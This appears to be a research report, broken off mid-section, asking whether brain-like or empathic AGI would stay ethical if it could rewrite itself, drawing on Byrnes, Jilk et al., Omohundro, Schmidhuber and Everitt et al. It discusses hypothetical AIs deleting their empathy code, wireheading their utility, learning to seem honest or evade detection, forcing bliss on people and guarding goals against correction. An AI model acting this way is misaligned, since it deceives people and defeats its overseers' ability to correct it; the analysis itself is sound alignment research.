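# Would a Brain-like or Empathic AGI Stay Ethical if It Could Modify Itself?

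## What "neuromorphic", "empathic" and "self-modifying" mean

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a system that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive tasks. Some AI safety researchers hope to make AGI decent in roughly the way people are by building in the drives behind compassion and respect for norms. This plan runs into trouble once the system can change its own code. Suppose engineers build an AGI that feels something like distress whenever it believes a person is suffering. At first this works as they hoped, and the system goes to some trouble to relieve the suffering it notices. Then, during routine work on its own software, it comes across the code that produces the distress and finds that it can change that code. It can now relieve its distress either by helping people, which it would have to keep doing as more people suffer, or by editing the code.

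Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who has worked on this plan for years, gives reasons to expect either outcome. In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025), he imagines harming aliens he will never meet, with no chance of being found out, and reports that the thought would hurt him as immediately as stubbing his toe. That explains why compassion can hold when nobody is watching. It also suggests why an AGI might want to edit out its compassion, since most people would happily switch off the pain of a stubbed toe. In *Plan for mediocre alignment of brain-like model-based RL AGI* (2023), Byrnes considers a similar case, an AGI that wants people to flourish and could edit itself into falsely believing that they do. He thinks it would refuse. He argues that someone who loves the moon and hears that a villain plans to blow it up would not try to convince themselves that "the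 moon" is a paper circle taped to the ceiling. An agent judges a plan by its current values, and by those values deceiving itself is a terrible plan. One reader replied that humans fail at this all the time.

The moon argument applies only to a system that cares about the moon. An AGI that mainly wants people not to suffer gains nothing by deleting its distress, but for one that mainly wants to be rid of the distress, deletion is the easiest method. An observer might not be able to tell which the AGI wants until it finds the code.

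### Brain-like chips and brain-like design

Engineers often use "neuromorphic" for chips whose circuits pass brief pulses to one another, somewhat as neurons do. In *A method for the ethical analysis of brain-inspired AI*, Farisco, Baldassarre and colleagues (2024) say some of these systems do more computation per unit of energy and learn robustly. But such a chip could run a program that sorts photographs and has nothing like a social drive, so we can infer very little about a system's ethics from its hardware.

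In this report, a neuromorphic AGI, or "brain-like AGI", is one that imitates the essential computations of the human brain, on whatever hardware. Byrnes, in *What's the problem & Why work on it now?* (2024), describes researchers writing code with algorithmic ingredients similar to the brain's, so that the code does the intelligent things people do, and for the same underlying reasons. It doesn't matter to him whether they copy the brain's tricks or reinvent them. They could also leave out a lot, since some people live independently without a cerebellum. The code could run on ordinary silicon chips, and he estimates that even a server drawing a thousand times as much power as a brain would cost less to run than his local minimum wage.

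Farisco and colleagues add a reason not to copy the brain too faithfully. Some of its features may reflect the limits of living tissue rather than good computation. For example, pulses may be unnecessary in a machine, because copper carries signals better than cell membranes do. They treat biological realism as a matter of degree and of level, so a system can resemble the brain in its neurons but differ from it in what it computes. The level that matters for ethics is motivation, and there a "brain-like" system may be less like us than the term suggests. Byrnes expects a brain-like AGI to have radically nonhuman motives by default, because its designers can copy the brain's learning mechanisms and leave out the parts that make people care about each other.

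Whole brain emulation is a different project, which copies one particular brain. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, define it as a computational model that matches a brain's internal causal dynamics at a chosen level of detail. It remains a long way off. As of their report, no method had recorded individual spikes from more than 90% of an animal's neurons at once, in any species. *Uploading Brain into Computer* (2018) assumes that an emulation would inherit the traits of the person copied and then change through its own experiences. Its kindness would therefore depend, at least at first, on who was copied. A brain-like AGI is not copied from a particular person, so someone has to decide what will motivate it.

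Today's language models differ from both. *Bounded Alignment* (2025) places them in a statistical tradition rather than a biological one. Byrnes, in *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"* (2026), holds that their abilities come overwhelmingly from imitation learning, meaning learning to produce what people have written, and that nobody can extrapolate from them to brain-like AGI. Zanichelli and colleagues give the example of a language model trained on one person's diary, which will reproduce the diary's style and opinions. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, the model will most likely make one up, whereas a true emulation would consult the memory or report that it had none. The same could apply to kindness, since a model that has read the writing of many kind people can write as they do, whatever is going on inside it.

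Byrnes probably draws the line too sharply. Developers also train language models by reward. A commenter on *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* points out that the Claude models already reason in detail about somewhat unfamiliar moral cases, using intuitions that come from human text and later training. Still, nobody has announced a brain-like AGI, and experiments on language models apply to one only by analogy.

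### Reward functions and innate drives

A reward function is the part of a learning system that scores what happens as good or bad, and so shapes what the system comes to want. Innate drives are the built-in sources of reward in a brain or a brain-like system: hunger, pain, the various social drives. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* gives a plain account of how Byrnes divides the brain, into one part that learns from experience and another, mostly hardwired, that sets the goals and hands out the rewards. In *Two subsystems* (2026) he puts the learning part at more than nine-tenths of the volume. Humans and squirrels, on this picture, have vaguely similar learning machinery. The human brainstem rewards social standing and the squirrel's rewards burying nuts, and the two animals end up wanting different things. (Byrnes admits that this is oversimplified.)

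A learning system with no reward does not develop a purpose on its own. Byrnes's example is MuZero, a program that learns to play games. If its reward were fixed at zero, it would produce random outputs forever and would not start pursuing justice. In a brain-like AGI, the programmers would fill what he calls the "reward function slot" with whatever code they liked. Some human drives, such as curiosity, may be necessary for intelligence. He argues that the social ones are optional, and that a programmer could instead put in a drive to increase a company's bank balance.

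Goals, unlike drives, are partly learned. The wish to get out of debt, for example, comes from innate drives and from learning about money. This matters for the AGI that can edit its distress. If it deleted the code for distress, its learned desire to help people would presumably remain at first. But the desire would have lost the reward that sustained it, and further learning might erode it, much as a depressed person stops wanting to do things that used to be enjoyable.

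### Reading, feeling and caring

"Empathy" covers at least two abilities. Cognitive empathy is working out what another person thinks or feels, with or without caring about it. Affective empathy is feeling some of what one believes the other person feels. People also often use "empathy" to mean concern for another person's welfare, which is wanting that person's life to go well.

A good manipulator needs only cognitive empathy. A man who telephones a recent widow and pretends to be from her bank has to sense that she is frightened, that she is ashamed of not understanding the account, and that a patient voice will calm her. He does not have to feel any of her fear, and he would be worse at the job if he did. Byrnes, in *Two subsystems*, describes knowing a couple of high-functioning sociopaths who understood the world and themselves perfectly well while apparently missing some of the usual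 social instincts. Two acquaintances are thin evidence about sociopaths in general, but they are enough to show that a person can have this understanding without all of those instincts. Honesty and deceit both require cognitive empathy, because one needs a model of what someone believes both to avoid misleading them and to avoid getting caught misleading them. Byrnes suspects that a learning system would learn to avoid getting caught first, because it would learn this directly from other people's annoyance.

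Affective empathy and concern can also occur without each other. A train passenger upset by a crying baby may move to another carriage, while someone else sends money every month to a hospital on another continent without feeling anything in particular. People can even respond strongly to an enemy's suffering by enjoying it, a human drive that Byrnes would rather leave out of an AGI.

Proposals for an empathic AGI build in the feeling of empathy in the hope that it will produce concern for others. Those discussed in Byrnes's *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026) start from two kinds of reward. What he calls Sympathy Reward comes from thinking that someone one cares about feels good, and Approval Reward comes from thinking that such a person thinks well of oneself. The thought of someone in pain only has to produce a negative score, so the machine need not be conscious.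 An AGI with access to its own distress code is in the position of the train passenger, but instead of changing carriages it could remove the distress response itself.

### Four kinds of self-modification

Self-modification is a system's changing of its own desires, reward function, code or successors, by deliberate act or as a side effect. It comes in four kinds:

1. Ordinary learning that shifts desires. Someone tries a new activity, finds it very pleasant and wants to do it again. (Learning that Kampala is the capital of Uganda changes only beliefs.)
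2. Choosing experiences in order to shape later desires. Byrnes has always avoided cigarettes, because he does not want to become someone who craves them.
3. Editing the reward function or other code. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, imagine an agent that plays chess by typing its moves into a text interface. It discovers a bug that lets it type a command instead, and the command sets its utility function, the rule by which it scores outcomes, to a constant 1. Its score is now perfect whatever happens on the board, and all that remains is to stop anyone from changing the rule back.
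4. Building a successor. An AGI could make a copy of itself and give the copy different rules for updating its desires.

People learn new tastes and choose their experiences all the time, but they rarely edit their brains directly because, as Byrnes remarks, brain surgery is a lot harder than modifying code. Human experience is therefore an unreliable guide to what an AGI would do if it could edit itself directly.

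Everitt and colleagues think it would be hard to prevent a capable agent from being able to modify itself. An agent that is part of the world it acts on, and can act in versatile enough ways, can in principle act on itself. A humanoid robot, for example, might plug itself into a terminal and patch its code. A Mars rover could also change its future behaviour by accident, if it drove into a rock and damaged its computer. Everitt and colleagues distinguish changing an agent's policy, the rule it uses to choose actions, from changing its utility function. A new utility function changes how the agent judges outcomes as well as how it acts, so the agent may later approve of the change by a standard that the change itself introduced.

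Their definition is narrower than the one above in that it excludes ordinary learning, because a program that learns by trial and error still follows a single fixed rule for turning its history into its next action. This exclusion is sensible for their mathematics, but it would leave out too much for the question of lasting ethics, since an agent can gradually learn desires that it would have refused to install in one step. Such gradual change is value drift, whether or not the agent would have approved of it beforehand.

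An AGI may also be able to change itself without wanting to. According to a well-known argument, goal-directed agents tend to protect their current goals, because changing them would make those goals harder to achieve. Whether this tendency is good depends on the goals. Someone who avoids cigarettes so as not to start craving them is protecting sound desires, but a badly motivated AGI could likewise avoid experiences that might have corrected it.

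### What "reliably ethical" would require

This report uses "ethical" in a modest sense, to describe a system that does not deceive, harm or override people for its own ends and gives some weight to how their lives go. Behaving this way on an ordinary day, while its makers are watching, shows little about whether a system is reliably ethical. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes worries about whether human-like motives would stay stable under new technologies and ideas, extreme imbalances of power, and the ability to self-modify. This report adds temptation, so a reliably ethical system must keep behaving this way under four conditions.

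Good conduct has to carry over to new situations. A moral word such as "helpful" combines associations that usually, but not always, occur together. For example, it may be unclear whether talking an unhappy religious fundamentalist out of the faith is helpful. A person facing such a case consults their feelings again and somehow reaches a decision. Byrnes does not know what an AGI without those feelings would do, and suggests that it might form a preference almost at random.

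An AGI's ethics have to hold even when it would gain from acting wrongly and nobody would know. Byrnes imagines an all-powerful being offering him a small bubble tea for his spouse if he agrees to let it vaporise a planet of happy aliens. He would refuse, and a reliable AGI would have to refuse as well, even if it were offered something it badly wanted.

Great power would test an AGI's ethics more than secrecy would. When Byrnes feels tempted to say something dishonest, he pictures getting caught and feeling ashamed. A vastly more capable system could devise lies that nobody would ever expose, so if picturing getting caught was all that kept it honest, it would no longer have a reason to be.

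A reliable system may revise itself, including its values, provided that it still treats people well afterwards. Requiring that its values never change would be a bad standard. Byrnes describes a dilemma for designers. If they leave an AGI's values open, they cannot say what it will want after radical changes in technology and understanding. If they lock the values in, they rule out moral growth and build something brittle. Values are reflectively stable if their holder would keep them after examining them and gaining the power to change them. Reflective stability would help a system keep treating people well, but it would not be sufficient, because a ruthless agent might also examine its values and keep them.

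Humans have not been shown to meet these standards, because most have never held overwhelming power and none has been able to rewrite their own drives at will.

### The two claims

Seth Herd, an alignment researcher, co-wrote a paper in 2017 that reasoned about brain-like AGI by analogy with people. In *Anthropomorphizing AI might be good, actually* (2025), he still endorses much of the paper's logic, but no longer its rather optimistic conclusions. His reasons, given in the comments on the post, are that human social instincts are hard to reverse-engineer, so an AGI probably won't have them, and that people are not well aligned outside their particular social setting, which an AGI would not share.

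Even if engineers manage to copy the instincts, the claim that built-in empathy does not guarantee lasting ethics still needs testing. One way that a system with working empathy could lose that empathy, or keep it and still behave badly, would be enough to prove the claim. The likelihood of such failures matters more, but is much harder to estimate.

The other claim is that conduct in isolation differs from conduct in a society, where "isolation" might mean a lack of company or a lack of anyone strong enough to object. Living in a society could make conduct better or worse. Herd blames genocide and slavery partly on ordinary people who went along with their peers because their families would have suffered if they refused. Either claim could be true without the other. An AGI might keep all its empathy code and behave worse once nobody could stop it. Another might delete the code and still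 behave well as long as others could see what it did and punish it.

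## How human-like drives are meant to produce ethical conduct

### Reasoning about an AGI as one would about a person

Jilk, Herd, Read and colleagues (2017) argue in *Anthropomorphic reasoning about neuromorphic AGI safety* that neuromorphic AGI is an exception to the warning, common in AI safety and usually sound, against treating computers as people. They observe that the builders of such an AGI will use models of human cognition both to design it and to assess it. Facts about how people behave are therefore evidence about the AGI, though not about a chess program. For example, if long isolation makes people suspicious, the builders have some reason to worry about isolating the AGI.

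Jilk and colleagues want to give the AGI basic drives, including curiosity and social drives such as affiliation, caregiving and cooperation. These come before concepts and language, as a baby's hunger does. The social drives would direct the AGI towards people's welfare, and they suspect that the AGI may also need these drives to become intelligent at all. This seems plausible, because a child with no interest in other people would have little reason to listen to them and would miss most of what there is to learn.

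Their suspicion conflicts with the philosopher Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which Everitt, Lea and Hutter (2018) describe in *AGI Safety Literature Review* as the claim that essentially any level of intelligence is compatible with any type of goal. If a brain-like system could not become intelligent without social drives, the thesis would be false of brain-like systems. That would be reassuring, because a programmer who left out the social drives would get an unintelligent machine instead of an intelligent and ruthless one.

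The argument probably proves less than that. Learning from people requires an interest in them, but one can be interested in people without wishing them well. In *Social drives 2* (2025), Byrnes proposes that humans have an innate drive to think about and interact with others, which he treats as separate from the circuit behind compassion. An AGI with this drive but not that circuit might learn a great deal from people without caring about them at all.

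Jilk and colleagues also propose rewards that satiate, as human appetites usually do. A fifth pancake, for example, is less rewarding than the first. Satiation would presumably make an AGI less extreme than the one in the standard AI safety example, which wants paperclips and turns everything it can reach into them. But people who have just eaten still stock their freezers, and a satiated AGI might likewise act to secure its future supply. It is also unclear whether sympathy should satiate. If it does, an AGI that has comforted a hundred people may have no wish to comfort the next one, but sympathy that never satiates would be as open-ended as the drive to make paperclips.

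Their remaining proposal is to raise the AGI well, among varied and mostly kind people. Whether that would work depends on what its social drives are and how contact with people affects them. Jilk and colleagues agree with Byrnes that researchers have to answer those questions first.

### From a face to a reward

Byrnes has tried to describe the social drives in enough detail that a programmer could code them. He looks for them in the hardwired part of the brain that produces rewards, which he calls the steering part and locates in the hypothalamus and brainstem. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024), which summarises his proposal, explains that he looks there because the learning part of an adult brain is far too complex to understand directly.

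The obstacle is that nothing in the steering part corresponds to what a person has learned. Suppose Jun tells you that Xiu thinks you are cute, an example from Byrnes's *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024). The news is pleasant, so something in the steering part must have responded to it. But your ideas of Xiu and of being cute are unlabeled patterns that your cortex built up during your life, so evolution could not have wired in a reaction to Xiu.

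Byrnes's solution starts with crude detectors in the brainstem that check raw sight and sound. One reacts to skittering shapes, which works well enough for spiders, although centipedes also set it off. Others react to faces, voices and the way people walk. Byrnes proposes that these switch on a single signal in the steering part, which roughly means that you are thinking about another person.

Learning then extends the signal to people who are not there. When the signal comes on, a learning circuit links it to whatever you are thinking about, so similar thoughts can trigger it later. These links are sensible because your brain shifts your attention to whatever caused the signal. If a spider appears while you are daydreaming about Taylor Swift, your attention moves to the spider, and you become nervous of spiders rather than of Taylor Swift.

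The next step produces the brief echo of another person's feelings. Your brain has learned from your own body what goes with each of your concepts for feelings. The concept of stress, for instance, goes with a pounding heart. When the signal for another person comes on, Byrnes suggests, your brain stops attending to your own body for a fraction of a second. During that time, your concepts of feelings adjust to fit the rest of your thoughts, which are about the other person. If Zoe looks stressed, your concept of stress becomes active. The circuit that learned to link this concept to your own pounding heart then sends a stress signal to the steering part. Because the signal for another person is also on, the steering part processes the stress as hers.

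In Byrnes's example, Zoe is a tyrannical boss. Seeing her makes you tense, through a different circuit that has learned how conversations with her usually go. You can dread talking to her while also registering that she is in a good mood. Byrnes cautions that "empathy" may be too grand a word for the echo, since it does not require you to take Zoe's point of view. The echo also covers only feelings. If you imagine Zoe looking at a saxophone, the steering part cannot use that, because it has no concept of a saxophone. It works with a small stock of innate states such as pleasure, pain and arousal.

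Two more quantities determine how Zoe's feelings affect you. One is whether you regard her as a friend or an enemy. The other is the jolt of alertness you get on noticing her, which is larger when the encounter matters more, so that your boss's mood moves you more than your neighbour's. In rough outline:

reward ≈ (how good or bad she seems to feel) × (positive for a friend, negative for an enemy) × (how much the encounter matters)

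If Zoe is your friend, you find her pleasure rewarding and her pain unpleasant, but if she is your enemy, these reactions reverse and you enjoy her pain.

In Byrnes's proposal, the same circuit produces both Sympathy Reward and Approval Reward. You get Sympathy Reward when you think of a friend who is occupied with something else. But the detectors respond especially strongly when someone looks you in the eye or calls out to you, and that person is then almost always thinking about you. So you learn to want that person to feel good *about you*, which is Approval Reward. Byrnes thinks people differ in which occasions trigger the circuit most, and that this is why some care far more about being liked than about anyone's suffering. One reader of *Social drives 2* described herself as acutely sensitive to other people's opinions of her and almost unconcerned about their distress.

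Byrnes says he becomes less confident as his account goes on. He regards the division of the brain and the simple detectors as solid, but the circuit for compassion and spite as speculative. In *Symbol grounding & human social instincts*, part of a series he began in 2022, he argues that rodent studies have clearly shown that small groups of cells in the hypothalamus produce innate social reactions. Other experimenters have found that rats will choose the arm of a maze that helps another rat, and will free a trapped rat if they are on friendly terms with it. But Byrnes points out that neither result requires an echo of feelings, since a rat might just find the happy squeaks of other rats rewarding. As far as he knows, nobody has found the cells that would distinguish friend from enemy. In *We need a field of Reward Function Design* (2025), he asks for wiring maps of the brain and other data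 to test his "armchair hypothesizing".

Engineers could build the circuit whether or not human brains contain it. But if our brains work some other way, the fact that many people turn out decent is no evidence that an AGI with this circuit would too.

### Why sympathy alone would lead to forced bliss

If a powerful AGI had Sympathy Reward as its only social drive, it would want people to feel more pleasure and less pain, and it would accept any method that worked. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes imagines it strapping everyone to tables on heroin drips. It might also kill us all and fill the universe with "hedonium", hypothetical matter arranged to experience as much pleasure as possible. He grants that worse futures exist, but he thinks the vast majority of people would not want this one.

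Sympathy Reward depends on how people feel, and not directly on what they want their lives to contain. A woman might spend ten years on a novel that makes her miserable and still badly want to finish it. An AGI with only Sympathy Reward would have reason to respect her wish only to the extent that giving up the book would make her unhappy. It would lose that reason if it drugged her so that she didn't mind giving up the book.

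In *Social drives 1* (2025), Byrnes argues that sympathy also gives us some motive to slip antidepressants into an unhappy friend's drink, or to put the friend into an "experience machine", an imaginary device that supplies pleasant illusions for life. He counts lobotomies as a historical case. Most people feel this motive weakly, if they notice it at all, and would be appalled to act on it.

### What approval adds, and what it costs

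Byrnes thinks that Approval Reward usually stops us. Someone about to drug a friend's drink is likely to imagine the friend finding out, which is immediately unpleasant because human brains generate real rewards and punishments in response to mere thoughts. Byrnes explains this with another spider example. If an animal got a negative reward only while it could see a spider, it would learn to solve the problem by closing its eyes. The negative reward therefore has to persist when the animal can't see the spider but believes it is near.

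Imagined approval is also rewarding, so people seek it. Byrnes guesses that a typical person may think about how they look to others 10,000 times a day, often without noticing. He thinks this produces pride. Someone whose friends admire reading will come to see their love of books as part of who they are and their urge to go for a walk as a lapse, though with other friends they might have felt the opposite. He argues that this affects what people want to want, and how they would change themselves if they could. An AGI with Approval Reward might therefore be slower to override us, and its pride might influence which of its own desires it chose to keep.

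A person who takes pride in respecting other people's choices has a reason not to drug the friend, regardless of how much pleasure the drug would produce. Byrnes compares this to virtue ethics, the moral tradition that starts from good character rather than good results. He also points out that people can care how they would look to Jesus or a cartoon character, even though they have no hope of manipulating either into thinking better of them. This is his main reason for thinking that Approval Reward can produce more than a desire for praise.

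The drive for approval also produces a desire for praise, which Byrnes blames for sycophancy, credit-grabbing and much bureaucratic cowardice. The drive has hardly any moral content of its own. People may win approval by being honest, ruthless or good at skateboarding, depending on whom they admire. Thirteen-year-olds, for example, tend to admire seventeen-year-olds. Programmers would have at least one advantage over parents, because they could choose whom the AGI admires, using software that recognises the chosen people on video.

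Even if the AGI wants the approval of a good person, that might not help much. Suppose this person, Hugh, values honesty. Hugh approves of the AGI's honest answers, but he also approves of other things, and all these occasions have in common is his approval. Byrnes therefore expects the AGI to learn to seem honest. He is more hopeful about pride that grows out of something the AGI itself enjoys. Someone who loves the taste of wine comes to admire people who know about wine, and then takes pride in being like them. Similarly, an AGI that hated being confused and enjoyed understanding things might come to take pride in being truthful and clear. Byrnes believes he became scrupulous about honesty this way, and he concedes that copying his own temperament may appeal to him because it is familiar. He also concedes that someone who understood algorithms but had never met a human would find the plan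 crazy.

Designers would still have to balance the two rewards. Byrnes discusses this in a dialogue between a pessimist and an optimist. The pessimist worries that an AGI that wanted both to create universal bliss and to respect social norms might bring about that bliss by gradually shifting the norms, perhaps without intending to. The optimist answers that an AGI with foresight would see where the shifts were leading and, if it cared about the norms, would stop. The optimist also argues that some strength of Sympathy Reward must be right, since an overwhelming amount leads to forced bliss and a tiny amount does nothing.

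That last argument is shaky, for the reasons given in the pessimist half. Sympathy might start to dominate at almost the same strength at which it starts to matter, and nobody knows where any comfortable range in between would be. The human case is better evidence, since most people have both rewards and do not force bliss on anyone, although they have also never had the means to. A reader of *6 reasons why "alignment-is-hard" discourse seems alien to human intuitions* (2025) asked Byrnes whether an AGI would modify itself, or learn to fool people, to get more approval. He replied that he had "strong concerns that Approval Reward won't work on AGI", though no proof that it can't. Some of those concerns are about situations where one party is far more powerful than the other.

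### Why a good upbringing is not enough

A loving upbringing could not replace human-like drives in an AGI. Byrnes points out that people have tried raising wolves and chimpanzees in loving families, and that such stories often end in terrible injuries. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky has argued that children respond to kindness by becoming kind because natural selection gave them brains that respond in that way. A machine will not respond that way unless someone designs it to, so one whose only goal is to make paperclips will keep that goal however kindly it is raised.

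Jilk and colleagues avoid this mistake because they propose installing the social drives before bringing up the AGI. Byrnes thinks this would probably work as an upbringing, but he doubts that it would be practical or that its effects would last. Parents can shape a child's behaviour at home, but a child who later moves to a distant city gradually settles into whatever habits suit them there. A brain-like AGI would also keep learning after it left its makers, so in the long run its drives and environment might matter more than its childhood. Its childhood could still be important if the AGI did something irreversible early on or edited itself to make its early desires permanent.

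The practical difficulty is that talking with people takes time. Byrnes thinks a brain-like AGI might run a thousand times faster than a brain, though he is unsure of the figure. At that speed, it could have twenty years of experience in about a week. But people can only talk at their usual speed, so adding three thousand hours of conversation would stretch the week to more than four months. A company that required the conversations would fall behind one that skipped them.

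Byrnes suggests letting the AGI watch videos instead, since videos can run at any speed and their makers can mark which characters deserve admiration. But he notes that watching videos could produce Sympathy Reward and not Approval Reward, presumably because nobody on the screen is reacting to the AGI. Training only on videos would therefore leave out the reward that is supposed to prevent forced bliss, so some live conversation seems unavoidable. To save time, Byrnes proposes having, for example, ten copies of the AGI talk to ten people at once and then merging what the copies have learned.

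The programmers must first connect the rewards to the AGI's own concepts of human feelings. They could give it feelings like ours and copy the way our brains label them. Or they could let it form its own concepts of happiness and pain by watching people, then search its network for those concepts and label them by hand. Byrnes leans towards labelling by hand, but he would like a full working model of human emotions to guide the search, and nobody has one. The labels may also stop fitting as the AGI learns more.

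### Where the human comparison breaks down

Byrnes accepts that an AGI with human drives and a human upbringing would behave like a human if it fell within the human range in every respect, because everything we know about people would then apply to it. He is sure that no real AGI will meet this condition. It is unlikely to grow up in a human body in a human community, and it might have ten times as many neurons as would fit in a skull. Its drives would also be based on incomplete science. He suggests that researchers might realistically hope to understand the fifth of the circuitry that accounts for four-fifths of human social behaviour.

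Human conduct comes from drives and circumstances working together, so a single difference between humans and an AGI can be enough to spoil the inference from one to the other. For example, to a mind running a thousand times faster than ours, a person who pauses for ten seconds before answering has been silent for nearly three hours. We know a fair amount about how praise affects people when it arrives within a second or two, but very little about how it would affect a mind that has to wait hours for it, and more evidence about ordinary people would not help. To predict how such an AGI would behave, one would have to understand exactly how innate drives and experience combine to produce moral feelings, which Byrnes says would take a whole textbook that nobody has written.

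Extra intelligence is not a reason for optimism either. Byrnes sees no obvious link between intelligence and goodness in people. Among brilliant people, he contrasts the mathematician Emmy Noether, by all appearances a good person, with the physicist William Shockley, whom he detests.

A system that copies only part of the brain may also lack safeguards that a whole brain has, and Byrnes's own plan shows how this could happen by accident. He would like to leave out spite, and the obvious way is to fix the friend-or-enemy setting so that the AGI regards everyone as a friend. But we echo other people's feelings by reusing our own, so an AGI without spite might fail to recognise it in us. In *Social drives 2* he reluctantly suggests that an AGI may need a little spite, perhaps only during training.

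Turning off the hostile side of the circuit, as Byrnes wants to do, could also weaken the enforcement of norms. A reader of the same post argued that Approval Reward explains why people follow norms but not why anyone first began to punish those who break them. Byrnes replied that punishment grew out of ordinary hostility. If Alice wants pizza and her sister Beth keeps arguing for sushi, Alice starts to treat Beth as an enemy. Everyone learns that people get angry at what they oppose, and after that one can win the approval of honest friends by getting angry at a liar. Byrnes is not worried about losing this hostility, because he thinks sympathy for victims and some practical reasoning should be enough to make an AGI stand up to bullies. That may be right, but it is less obvious that they would be enough to make it act against tax evasion, where the victims are hard to picture.

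Some critics consider brain-like AGI inherently more dangerous than other kinds. Jilk and colleagues reply that other designs are no safer. The real world is too unpredictable for anyone to test an AGI in every situation it will meet, and they argue that no computation can establish in advance that all its actions will be acceptable. These limits apply to every kind of AGI, and we can at least compare a brain-like one with people. This partly answers the critics, but it does not show that a partial copy would be safe, and the comparison with people is least reliable for whatever the copy leaves out.

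If nobody can prove an AGI safe, people will still need a standard for judging one. Ali Minai argues in *Bounded Alignment* that both our expectations of AGI and our measures of its safety should draw much more on the only general intelligence we know, that of animals and above all humans. Minai thinks this would give a more realistic view of the technology and lead to better policy. We already judge people this way. We rely on a surgeon's training, record and colleagues in the room, without asking for proof that the surgeon will never act maliciously. But a surgeon's lapses affect one patient at a time. An AGI that was as dependable as a good surgeon but ran in a million copies would have a million times as many lapses, possibly all on the same day.

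### Which beings receive sympathy

Even with well-balanced drives, an AGI could direct its sympathy at the wrong things. The detectors that trigger human sympathy respond reliably to family members and not to bacteria, but people disagree about the cases in between. Some care about the feelings of flies, and others stop seeing bees as automatons after reading a blog post or learning that their friends are fond of bees.

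An AGI whose circle of concern is too narrow might treat some or all of us as we treat bacteria. If the circle is too wide, the AGI might look after the welfare of teddy bears with resources that people needed. In *Social drives 1*, Byrnes gives what he considers a real example of too wide a circle: Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who tried to help the company's chatbot LaMDA.

Sympathy can also fail towards someone who is plainly human. You may not be thinking of the person, or you may see them as an enemy, as unimportant, or as doing well when they are not. Byrnes adds that these errors are partly motivated, because noticing someone's pain is unpleasant and each error stops that discomfort. For example, this gave slave owners who believed their slaves were content a reason to keep believing it.

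For an AGI, Byrnes would imitate the human detectors with ordinary machine-learning software that recognises faces and voices. This might suit a household robot. But an AGI that managed a country's food supply would encounter most people as database records, which would not trigger those detectors. Its learned predictors might connect the records to people, as ours connect a name in a letter to a friend, but we learned to do that by first meeting our friends. A detector for human speech would also respond to any chatbot with a humanlike voice.

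Byrnes is inclined to tune the AGI to care about people specifically. Animals would benefit indirectly, because people generally want them treated well when this requires no sacrifice. Sales of cheap eggs suggest that many people won't pay more for animal welfare. The AGI's sympathy would not help a creature that could suffer but that no human cared about.

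## What formal models say about agents that can rewrite their values

Suppose engineers design an AGI's drives correctly, so that it starts out with sympathy for people and pride in treating them well. It can still edit itself. A well-known argument concludes that it would leave these values alone, and researchers have since worked out mathematically which kinds of agent the argument applies to.

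### Why an agent would protect its goals

An agent can judge a change to itself like any other action, by asking whether it would serve what the agent wants now. Changing what it wants will usually serve those wants badly. Yudkowsky illustrates this with Gandhi, who does not want anyone to be murdered. In the version in *Preference Stability*, on the website LessWrong, someone offers Gandhi a pill that would make him want to kill people. Gandhi refuses because he expects that he would murder people if he took it. He judges the pill by his present values, even though he might be perfectly happy with the murders after taking it.

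In *Gödel Machines*, Schmidhuber (2003) built this rule into a design for a program that can rewrite any of its own code. The program may make a change only after proving that the change will earn a higher score than leaving the code as it is. It may even replace its utility function if it can prove that the new function is better according to the old one. This requirement rules out every improvement that the program cannot prove, but it protects only the program's goal, not the rest of its code. Schmidhuber mentions that in environments where repeating one pleasurable action forever, as fast as possible, brings the most reward, the program may delete most of its own software, including the part that searches for proofs.

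In *AGI-08 Talk*, Omohundro (2009) argued that nearly every sufficiently powerful AI would protect its utility function. He imagined an arsonist persuading a book-loving agent to adopt the goal of burning books. The agent would then go on to destroy what it had loved, so it has good reason to work out exactly what its goals are and protect them.

Omohundro also doubted that designers could stop an AI from modifying itself by making it feel revulsion at the idea. If a modification would serve its goals, he expected the AI to look for a way around the revulsion, perhaps by building a second agent to do what it could not do itself. If he is right, revulsion at deleting its empathy would not be enough to make an AGI keep it, and the AGI would also have to want what empathy leads to.

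He allowed for a few exceptions. An agent might delete part of a large utility function to save memory, or start valuing revenge to deter attackers. *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013), a later piece on his website, adds agents under duress. A system that has become very poor might accept payment for promoting a marketer's products, and a defeated military system might give up some of its goals to avoid destruction. These agents still use the goals they have at the time to decide whether to accept the deal.

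### Deleting empathy, in numbers

Suppose the AGI from earlier, which can delete the code behind its distress, scores outcomes by the formula U = T + wW, where T is its success at its tasks, W is human welfare, and w is how much that welfare matters to it. If it keeps its empathy, it expects T = 10 and W = 4. If it deletes its empathy, it expects T = 16 and W = 1, because it would no longer stop working to help people.

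With w = 5, the scores are:

- keep empathy: 10 + 5 × 4 = 30
- delete empathy: 16 + 5 × 1 = 21

So the AGI keeps its empathy. Deleting it would gain 6 units of task success and lose 3 units of welfare, so the AGI would delete it only if w were below 2. With w = 1, for example, keeping empathy scores 14 and deleting it scores 17, so the AGI deletes its empathy even though it cares somewhat about people.

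The formula does not include distress, so this AGI keeps its distress only because it leads to better lives for people. If the AGI found a way to get W = 4 without the distress, it would have no reason to go on suffering, and people would be no worse off.

Now suppose the AGI scores each future by the values its successor would have. A successor without empathy might care only about tasks and score outcomes by 3T. Deletion then scores 3 × 16 = 48, which is more than 30, so the AGI deletes its empathy. This comparison is strange because the 48 and the 30 come from different scales. An AGI that compares them anyway could get an even higher score by choosing a successor that scores outcomes by 1,000T.

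### Hedonistic, ignorant and realistic agents

The 2016 paper by Everitt and colleagues, which introduced the chess agent that sets its own score to 1, formalizes this difference in a theorem. In their model, an agent repeatedly acts and then observes something. One part of each action affects the world, and the other selects the policy or utility function the agent will have at the next step. The agent can make any modification at any time. Real agents will have fewer opportunities to modify themselves, but this should not make an agent that behaves well in the model behave worse.

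The agent receives a utility between 0 and 1 at each step. A discount factor γ, also between 0 and 1, makes later steps count for less, so the total is the first utility plus γ times the second, plus γ² times the third, and so on. With γ = 0.9, the largest possible total is 10.

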